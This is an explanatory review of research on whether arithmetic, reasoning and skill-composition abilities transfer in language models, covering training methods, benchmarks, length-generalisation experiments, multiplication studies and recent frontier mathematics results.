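# Do Reasoning and Arithmetic Skills Transfer in Language Models, and How Can Evaluations Tell?

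## What does it mean for a skill to transfer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies train these models on a lot of mathematics and rank them by mathematics scores, partly because they believe that a model that gets better at solving equations also gets better at programming, science and planning. Machine-learning researchers call this carry-over transfer. However, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that most of the models they tested with strong mathematics scores failed to carry their gains into other domains. Whether a skill transfers depends on what the model practised, which tasks it was then given, and how much help it had.

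### How a model acquires a skill

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text cut into tokens (words, parts of words, or digits). At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the text includes sums, price lists and textbooks, the model learns some arithmetic. Researchers who study a later round of training use "base model" to mean the model before that round.

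Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same objective on chosen examples. In the notation of Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a question $x$ comes with an example answer $y$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token $y_t$ of the example answer. The loss is small when the model finds every token of that answer likely. For reasoning tasks, $y$ is a worked solution followed by the final answer, and a stronger model has often written both. Yu and colleagues argue that long worked solutions make a model absorb genuine problem-solving mechanics. The formula does not guarantee this, because a model that picks up only the surface habits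 of the solutions lowers the loss too, and the same survey lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the method's weaknesses.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a problem, without example solutions. A program checks each final answer against the known one, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Huan and colleagues used a common variant called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

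LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does either kind of fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside a weight matrix $W$. Their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The model computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, training changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

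Many models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before an answer. A prompt that asks for steps or shows a worked example often produces one without changing the weights. SFT on worked solutions trains this behavior into the weights, and RL can strengthen it because attempts that work through the steps tend to receive the reward more often.

### Transfer, and what can pass for it

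Suppose a model trains on task A, and a researcher tests it on task B before and after. The transfer from A to B is the change in the score:

$$T(A \to B) = \text{score on } B \text{ after training on } A \;-\; \text{score on } B \text{ before}.$$

Transfer can be positive, zero or negative. When a model loses an ability it had before training, researchers call this forgetting. The tests before and after training have to run under the same conditions, with the same prompt, output length limit and tools. Otherwise, the difference in scores will mix the effect of training with that of the conditions.

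A rise in the score can also come from a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the tested items but fails on other items of the same task. For example, 34 × 27 must end in 8 because 4 × 7 = 28. If only one option in a multiple-choice question ends in 8, a model can pick it without working out the full product. The rule fails when another option also ends in 8.

Shortcuts are one reason to distinguish performance from capability. Performance is the score a model got on a particular test, and capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. A claim about capability has to specify those conditions, since almost any model can do long multiplication with a calculator. In an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a model was asked for 299 × 89, 378 × 64 and 952 × 76, and got only the last one right. When the prompt included a worked method for multiplication, the same model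 got all three right with no change to its weights. Three products are too few to measure anything, but they show how a model can score poorly on a task it is able to do. A high score can also overstate capability, either because the model used a shortcut or because of contamination, where the training data contained the test items or their answers.

The worked method in that prompt is an example of elicitation, because it brought out an ability the model already had. Training can do the same. A model that scores higher on B after training on A may have learned something new that helps with both tasks, or it may only have picked up the habit of writing out its steps, which it was already able to do. The formula for $T$ gives the same number in both cases.

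### A ladder of distance

Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the training task, and far when the resemblance is loose. For example, if a model was trained to multiply two-digit numbers, such as 34 × 27 = 918, we can test it on tasks that are progressively less similar to that one.

| Rung | Example problem | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 58 × 46 | Only the digits |
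| Longer numbers | 5,831 × 4,627 | More digits, more partial products, more carries |
| New wording | A hall has 34 rows of 27 seats. How many seats is that? | The model has to find the multiplication in a sentence |
| Another operation | 918 ÷ 27 | A different procedure on familiar numbers |
| A combination of skills | The hall has 34 rows of 27 seats, 150 seats are broken, and the rest sell at 12 pounds each. What does a full house bring in? | Reading, subtraction and two multiplications, in the right order |
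| Another domain | Write a program that takes a seating plan and finds the longest run of free seats | Almost everything, apart from working in careful steps |

A skill can transfer to one kind of problem and not to another, so each kind has to be tested separately. A model might multiply any pair of two-digit numbers but fail at four digits, or it might manage four digits but fail on a word problem that requires the same multiplication.

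The order of the rungs is a rule of thumb, because it reflects how different the problems look to a person, and a model receives them in another form. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, note that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, represents a whole number of up to three digits as a single token, while the Qwen models from Alibaba represent each digit as a separate token. Going from three digits to four therefore changes Llama 3's input from a single token to a sequence of tokens, but only lengthens the sequence for Qwen.

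A gap in accuracy between easier and harder problems does not measure transfer. Bolton and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on multiplication. It got 66.6% of products right when neither number had more than two digits, and 26.5% when both had three. These results show how one model's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. To learn whether practice on short products helps with long ones, researchers have to train the model on short products and test it on long ones before and after the training.

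Higher up, a wrong answer gets harder to interpret. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that word problems combine understanding the language, planning the solution and doing the calculation, so the final answer alone does not show which of these went wrong. A model that gets the hall's takings wrong may have forgotten the broken seats or miscalculated 768 × 12.

### Why mathematics, and which tests

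Mathematics became the usual proxy for reasoning largely because answers are easy to check. Huan and colleagues describe math problems as well-posed, with unambiguous solutions and answers that are often a single number or expression. A program can check thousands of these answers without a human reader, which is useful for leaderboards and for RL, where the result of each check becomes a reward.

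Checking only the final answer misses errors in the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They were training a verifier, a second model that judges solutions, and its training data counted these solutions as correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had humans judge each step instead, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the resulting improvement at about 8%. But marking every step by hand takes a lot of labour, and final-answer checks remain the common reward. A mathematics score therefore usually counts right answers, regardless of how the model reached them.

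Seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) come up again and again in research on transfer:

- GSM8K: 8,500 school word problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues, who built the set, expected a bright middle-school pupil to solve them all.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition-style problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty.
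- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students with 15 questions a paper. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench: programming-contest problems, which test cases check automatically. Each carries its publication date, so an evaluator can choose problems newer than a model's training data.
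- MMLU-Pro: about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects, among them law, history and engineering, most with ten options.
- IFEval: about 500 requests with instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.

Huan and colleagues classify GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench as tests of reasoning outside mathematics, and IFEval as a task that needs little reasoning. Programs can grade all three, so automatic checking also works outside mathematics, though it came first and was easiest there.

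### In one step, with working, or with a calculator

"Can the model multiply?" is three questions, depending on what the model may do before it answers.

To compute 34 × 27 in one step, the model has to write the product immediately. This is awkward because it writes from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Before it writes the 9 in 918, it must work out what the lower columns contribute. With a chain of thought, it can first write 34 × 20 = 680 and 34 × 7 = 238, then add them. With a tool, it only has to write the expression or a line of code, and a calculator or interpreter returns the result.

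The gap between the first two is large. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight frontier models 500 problems per task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. On its minimal reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about 21 tokens per multiplication and got 14.2% exactly right. On its highest setting, it wrote about 8,700 tokens and got 97.8%. For addition and subtraction, the scores on the two settings were 76.6% and 98.4%. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the closed models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. Writing more tokens doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly 12,000 per multiplication on its highest setting and got only 42.2% right. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do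 better in every mode.

Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same dependence in a much weaker model. Their six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. They also trained their models to mark calculations in the text, and a calculator filled in the results. Such tools are now so common that, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), they increasingly overshadow research on what models can calculate unaided. A score obtained with tools mostly measures whether the model chose the right calculation, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of whether the model can multiply.

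### How good the best models are now

Failures at long multiplication can give a badly outdated picture of what the best systems can do in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research-level problems, gave five systems ten problems, with 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a software harness built around the same model, solved nine. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best model had solved six or seven of the previous ten.

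On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, waits at least two years before it considers an award.

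Other claims are harder to assess. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that, on the same day, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution. The article also reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory while a committee of physicists examines it.

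The open-weight entrant in the October test, a system built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none of the ten problems. This matters for the evidence on transfer because experimenters need a model's weights to train it and compare it before and after, and most such experiments use open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Failures in those models don't show a limit on what GPT-6 Astra or Claude can do. The proofs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude don't settle how far mathematical training transfers either, since nobody outside the companies can retrain the models without the mathematics and compare the results.

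## Does arithmetic skill carry over to longer numbers, other operations and word problems?

Language models trained to do arithmetic on short numbers usually do badly on longer ones, unless the training or the number format is adapted to help. The evidence on other operations and on word problems is more mixed. Most of it comes from small open models, and some from tiny networks trained only to do arithmetic.

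### Why a longer sum is harder

To add 478 and 356 on paper, a person starts on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so they write 3 and carry 1, and finally 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which gives 834. Each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. All 200 occur in two-digit sums, so a person who can do every two-digit sum knows every fact that a hundred-digit sum requires.

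A language model has to write the leading digit of a sum before it has written out any of the carries. Longer numbers also allow longer chains of carries. For example, 445 + 554 = 999 but 446 + 554 = 1000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A model trained only on two-digit sums has had no examples of a carry passing through more than two columns.

The model also has to work out what each digit is worth. Nearly all language models are Transformers, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel and need separate information about the tokens' order. Suppose a model learns to add the tens digits in 78 + 56 by adding the first character to the fourth. That rule fails on 478 + 356, where the first character is a hundreds digit and the fourth is the plus sign.

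### How far models can now extrapolate

Researchers call success on inputs longer than the training examples length generalisation. Before 2025, they mostly pursued it by changing how a model receives or writes the numbers:

- Reversal writes every number with the units first, so that carries move in the same direction as the writing. 47 + 85 = 132 becomes 74 + 58 = 231. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which uses this format as well as the normal one, notes that it shortens the distance over which the model has to carry information.
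- Index hints put a label beside each digit, with the same label for the same column.
- Digit-aware position embeddings add information about a digit's place within its number to the list of values that represents it inside the network.
- Position coupling gives digits in the same column the same position number, so the 7, the 5 and the 3 in 478 + 356 = 834 all share one.
- Scratchpads have the model write out each column and carry before the answer.

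According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), such methods let Transformers handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary Transformers still struggle to extend even binary addition to longer numbers without index hints.

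The number base matters too. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a model needed several times fewer training integers in some bases than in others to reach 90% accuracy on new integers. Base 6 was among the easier bases, although numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8, so shorter inputs are not always easier to learn from.

Large commercial models were trained on far more arithmetic, but those from 2024 and 2025 still did worse on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell significantly below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Most models made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, even though the marking accepted any response that contained the right answer. Newer models may do better.

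Some specialised systems extrapolate much further. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained small controllers, which calculate one elementary step at a time, on 25 to 75 complete traces of binary additions with at most three digits. The successful controllers could then add two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of ones, which took about 50 million correct steps. Success varied with the training schedule, and further training did not always help. The paper also constructs controllers that reproduce the example traces without having the general procedure, so a perfect match doesn't guarantee that a controller has learned it.

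*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained several kinds of network to use tools to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits by numbers of one or two digits, then tested them with first numbers of up to 1,000 digits. The paper attributes length generalisation in state space models to repeated tool use. These models are an alternative to the Transformer that compresses the text so far into a memory of fixed size. In the paper's addition experiments, models generalised little or not at all to longer numbers without a tool, without written steps or with only one round of tool use. Short examples can therefore be enough to learn a procedure that works on much longer numbers, but these systems had help that a model trained only on questions and answers doesn't get.

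### A failure that comes in stages

A low score on longer sums doesn't show whether the model lost track of the columns, mishandled a carry or made some other mistake. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates these problems in a very small one-layer Transformer. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training examples in some respect.) The model trained on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056, and got 92.0% of them right.

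Shintani then added a zero to the front of each number in the same sums, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%. The arithmetic was the same, so the layout alone caused the failure. A simplified version of position coupling got more individual characters right but no complete answers. Including the padded sums in training raised accuracy on them to 44.3% but lowered accuracy on the original format to 58.9%.

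The next problem came from a pattern in the training data. Two two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1, and it was 1 exactly when the tens column produced a carry. The model had learned to use the hundreds digit to signal that carry. For 478 + 356, this produces a 1 where the correct digit is 8. Training on examples that targeted this error made the model favour the correct digit over the carry signal, but training on extra copies of familiar sums did not, so the content of the new examples mattered more than the amount of training.

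Even then, the model rarely got the whole answer right. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, it got the first two digits right 68.9% of the time, but only 4.8% of those answers also had the correct last two digits. Shintani gave a model with the carry problem repaired different kinds of extra training. Training on the leading digits barely helped, training on the last digits helped somewhat, and training on the last digits in the context of the correct leading ones helped most.

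A larger version with two layers showed the same pattern. When it got the leading digits right but the answer wrong, only the tens digit was wrong in 95 to 97% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one. A last set of targeted examples reduced this error, and accuracy on the hardest sums improved in nine of ten runs.

| Problem | Sums in the test | Correct without the repair | Correct with it |
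|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two-digit sums with extra zeros | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit used as a carry signal | Three-digit, carry into the hundreds | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Last digits don't fit the leading ones | Three-digit, carry into the hundreds | 41.6% | 70.0% |
| Tens digit too high or too low | Three-digit, carry into the thousands | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The table's rows come from separate experiments, and the last row uses the larger model, so they don't all describe the same model. The later repairs also added examples from outside the two-digit set. Two-digit practice alone produced almost no correct three-digit answers. Results from a model this small can't establish that large models fail in the same order, but they do show that one score can hide several different faults.

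The choice of test also matters. Shintani built a baseline that only looked up digit steps from the training sums. It solved every sum in a random 20% held back from training, since the other 80% already contained all the steps. It solved none when the test instead used sums with long chains of carries that had been held back from training.

### Why multiplication needs the written steps

In multiplication, each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Number the digits of $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. Column $k$ of the product then has the total

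$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before and any missing digit counts as 0. The last digit of $t_k$ is the one to write, and the rest of it, $r_k$, is the carry to the next column. The first column has no incoming carry. For 34 × 27, column 0 is 4 × 7 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2. Column 1 is 4 × 2 + 3 × 7 = 29, plus the carry makes 31, so write 1 and carry 3. Column 2 is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. The product is 918. With two four-digit numbers, the busiest column has four products, and its incoming carry depends on every column to its right.

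In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. All the numbers were written with the units digit first, so the digits were already in the order in which carries move. When trained only on questions and answers, the network got about 1% of products completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

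The same small network answered all 1,000 new multiplication problems correctly after a different kind of training, called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the working, which for 12 × 34 is the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained and the network had to do the missing steps internally.

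Bai and colleagues tracked the error on each digit during ordinary training. The network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. They conclude that training settles on a partial solution that doesn't connect those four digits to all the products they depend on. In the successful network, the first layer calculated and stored products of digit pairs, and the second layer collected the ones used for each answer digit.

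Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by again training the network without written steps, but this time also having it predict the column total including the carry, $t_k$, at each answer digit. Accuracy rose to 99%. Since the network and the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the missing intermediate totals caused the failure. However, the added target is specific to multiplication, and the experiment covers only four-digit numbers. They also mention earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the 1% is not a limit for every model and dataset.

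Wei (2026) disagrees about what makes the task hard, arguing in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distant connections arise because researchers put the whole problem on one line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits. Wei instead arranged the products of all digit pairs in a grid and trained a cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on binary numbers of two to six digits, the 321-parameter network got every test product right at lengths of up to 4,096 binary digits.

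This shows that multiplication is simple in a suitable layout, but the grid already contained all the products of digit pairs, and the training supplied the correct next step from random intermediate states. Wei gave the same grid and training to five other designs, including Transformers. They learned the single steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on larger grids. A better layout is therefore not enough for Transformers, the kind of network that most language models use.

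### From one operation to another

Few experiments directly test whether practice in one operation improves another. *To Infinity and Beyond* included addition problems in multiplication training, which slightly improved how well the models handled longer numbers when training lasted only 250 steps.

Joint training can have a larger effect when the tasks are closely related. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained Transformers on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one. The models could then do the first task at the longer length too. A model that fails on long inputs may therefore overcome the failure by training on a similar task at that length, without any long examples of the original task.

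A model that does well on one operation may do poorly on others. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 got nearly every multiplication right in one setting, but in that same setting it got 91.4% of divisions, 46.8% of exponentiations and 34.4% of standard deviations right. These scores don't measure transfer, but they show that arithmetic is too broad to summarize with a single score.

### Does practice with dates help with other dates?

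Calculating with dates and times is a more applied kind of arithmetic. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) divides each of two benchmarks, TRAM and Test of Time (ToT), into arithmetic questions, such as how long something lasted, and semantic questions, such as which event came first. If the arithmetic questions in both benchmarks rely on the same skill, practice on one set should help with the other.

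The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on each of the four sets separately. They used RL with LoRA and rewarded correct answers, then tested every model on all four sets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantic | ToT arithmetic | ToT semantic |
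|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantic | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| ToT arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| ToT semantic | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

All six models improved on whichever set they had trained on. Training on TRAM arithmetic raised ToT arithmetic scores by less than a point, and training on ToT arithmetic lowered TRAM arithmetic scores by 3.2 points. The one large gain on another set, an average of 11.1 points on TRAM semantic after training on TRAM arithmetic, came mostly from formatting. Both sets use the same template, which requires a multiple-choice letter, and models that learned to use it on TRAM arithmetic stopped giving unreadable answers on TRAM semantic. The median gain was only 1.9 points.

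One possible explanation is that the two arithmetic sets don't test the same skill. When GPT-4o rated how much quantitative reasoning each question required, it gave high ratings to 679 questions in ToT's semantic set but only 41 in its arithmetic set. The labels may therefore group questions that have little in common. That would weaken the case against a general arithmetic skill, but it would also make a benchmark's label a poor guide to where practice will help.

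More practice in quantitative reasoning didn't help either. Abbood and colleagues trained the six models on 428 questions about other subjects that required a lot of quantitative or logical reasoning. Both abilities improved by the study's own measure, but average accuracy on the temporal questions fell by 0.06 points. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks depend more on knowledge, such as how time normally works, than on calculation.

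Abbood and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on the two TRAM sets. Training on TRAM arithmetic raised ToT arithmetic by 3.7 points, almost as much as the 3.9 points it added on TRAM arithmetic. An arithmetic skill may have transferred, although the same training also raised ToT semantic by 1.9 points, and training on TRAM semantic raised TRAM arithmetic by 2.7. With only one model of this size, they could not tell whether the results differed from those of the smaller models because of scale or by chance.

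### Reading the problem and doing the sum

To solve a word problem, a model must choose the right calculation and then carry it out. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 50% of problems and gets the calculation right in 80% of those, for a score of 40%. If it learns to choose correctly in 60% of problems, its score rises to 48% with no improvement in arithmetic, and its score on bare sums stays the same.

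Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. They used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama 3.2 3B base model on one dataset at a time, then tested each version on GSM8K's word problems and on Goat, a set of short arithmetic problems with large numbers. Several of the training datasets contained only text classification tasks, such as judging whether a product review was positive.

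| Trained on | GSM8K | Goat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Flipkart product reviews | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Amazon product reviews | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Pile, toxic or harmless text | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| PAWS, paraphrase or not | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Magicoder, programming | 19.2% | 8.5% |
| Goat, bare arithmetic | 13.4% | 24.7% |
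| MetaMath, worked mathematics problems | 45.0% | 5.4% |

Training on reviews and toxic text raised GSM8K scores by 2.9 to 4.8 points. The average gain from these four sets was about 3.5 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on Goat. Krishna and colleagues attribute the difference to improved reading of the problems. In their analysis, the fine-tuned models improved on problems with certain grammatical structures, such as those that mark a number as the object of an operation. A model that misses such a cue may add two numbers when it should multiply them.

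The results only partly fit this explanation. Judging paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another also require close reading, yet training on those tasks slightly lowered GSM8K scores. The researchers suggest that some models also became less likely to stop before finishing the solution, which would raise scores without improving their understanding of the question. The figures are also inconsistent, since the model trained on Amazon reviews scores 13.0% on GSM8K in the main results but 3.3% in a separate test of wrong labels. The small gains therefore need replication before anyone relies on them.

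Training on MetaMath gives stronger evidence that a model can improve at word problems without improving at arithmetic with large numbers. It more than quadrupled the model's GSM8K score, but accuracy on Goat fell by a point. Krishna and colleagues suspect that this is because GSM8K needs only small numbers and Goat uses large ones. MetaMath also teaches long worked solutions, while Goat's answers are short. Training on Goat raised the GSM8K score by 3.6 points, less than half the 9.4-point gain from training on programming.

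## Can models combine skills they learned separately?

Language models usually get better at combining skills if their training includes examples of doing so, even short ones. When they are trained only on each skill separately, results range from no improvement to success on most new combinations. Most of the evidence comes from RL experiments on open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

### What a combination requires

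Researchers call it "composition" when a model combines two or more skills to solve a problem that none of them solves alone. The simplest form is a chain. Suppose $f$ adds an "x" to the end of a string and $g$ reverses a string. Then $g(f(\text{abc}))$ means applying $f$ first, which gives "abcx", and then $g$, which gives "xcba". The other order gives "cbax". A model that can do both steps must still get the order right, keep the intermediate result and use it in the next step.

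Problems that combine separately learned skills are a better test than harder problems of one kind, which a model can often solve by repeating a procedure it has already practised. With 20 skills there are 400 possible two-step chains and 8,000 three-step chains, and the number keeps growing with each added step, so no training set can cover every combination a model might need.

A model can combine skills and still score low on combined problems, because errors in the separate steps compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 30 steps of a 30-step problem right about 21% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to compare the score on combined problems with the score they would expect from the model's accuracy on each separate skill.

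### OMEGA's three types of generalisation

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three types of generalisation based on Margaret Boden's account of human creativity. Its 40 problem generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic.

| Type | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (the same method on a harder problem) | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
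| Compositional (two methods together) | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961. Separately, find the real roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
| Transformative (a different method) | How many five-letter words can you make from three c's, two a's and two t's? | How many words of length $n$ can you make from $n-1$ each of a, b and c? |

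In the compositional example, the polynomials factorise as $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. Using the two practised skills one after the other doesn't find it, because the only real root of the first polynomial is 1 and those of the second are 2 and −2. A model that compared real roots would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. Sun, Hu and colleagues chose problems like this to test whether a model could integrate two skills rather than only use them in turn.

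In the transformative example, counting case by case (three c's, then two, then one) works well for the training problem. This becomes unmanageable for a general $n$, where it is easier to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives $3^n-3$.

For each test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same patterns. Exploratory generalisation was often good. On Zebra Logic puzzles, in which clues determine who has what, accuracy was 30% before training. Training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on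 levels 1 to 4.

Combining skills was much harder. RL raised accuracy on rotating polygons, a separate skill, by nearly 70 points from a base of 13%, and the trained models often scored above 69% on the separate skills. On problems that required two skills together, most gains were about 6 points or less, and there was no gain on problems combining highest common factors with polynomial roots. Accumulated errors can't easily explain this, since such large gains on the separate skills should have clearly improved accuracy on the combined problems.

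On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at 0% after training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but there the model was still using the familiar method, on variants simple enough for it to work. On matrix rank, RL raised accuracy on the training type by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative problems from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had strengthened a method that didn't suit them.

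### Better results in programming

A few months later, several of the same researchers found that a model combined skills much better in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and give its position at a chosen time. The training problems covered six complications separately, with 1,000 problems for each: rotating objects, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers and several objects.

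For most of the first 200 training steps, almost no program passed all its tests. The pass rate then jumped to about 70%. The researchers call this grokking, a term for generalisation that appears abruptly after long training. If they had stopped at step 150, the results would have suggested that the model couldn't learn the task.

The trained model solved 60 to 70% of problems with combinations it had not practised, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training. It did worse on harder versions of the separate problems, solving 15 to 50% at medium difficulty and less than 10% at the hardest level. This is the reverse of the pattern in *OMEGA*, so neither type of generalisation is always easier. The model solved almost none of the transformative problems, which used special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

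In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that RL can teach a model to combine skills, in this case by nesting string functions it already knows. They conclude that models can acquire new skills this way, though other researchers dispute that RL creates new strategies at all.

### Why the results differ

Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the skills combine. A programmer can often merge two pieces of code with few changes to either. In a simulation, for example, one loop can update both the ball's speed under gravity and the position of a moving container's walls. *OMEGA*'s problems require a strategy that neither training set contained, as the polynomial example shows. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and amounts of training, and no experiment has varied only the kind of combination.

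Models can learn to combine mathematics problems when they are trained to do so. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. It trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three problems. A four-billion-parameter model got 69.4% right, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. However, the training included composition, and the problems only had to be solved in sequence.

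He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested directly whether models have to practise combining skills during training. They used tasks on data structures, such as lists. In a single-step task, a model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a chained task, it might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, ending with [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of each model trained on single-step tasks and another on chained tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training problems had a length of 5 to 10, and test problems had a length of up to 30.

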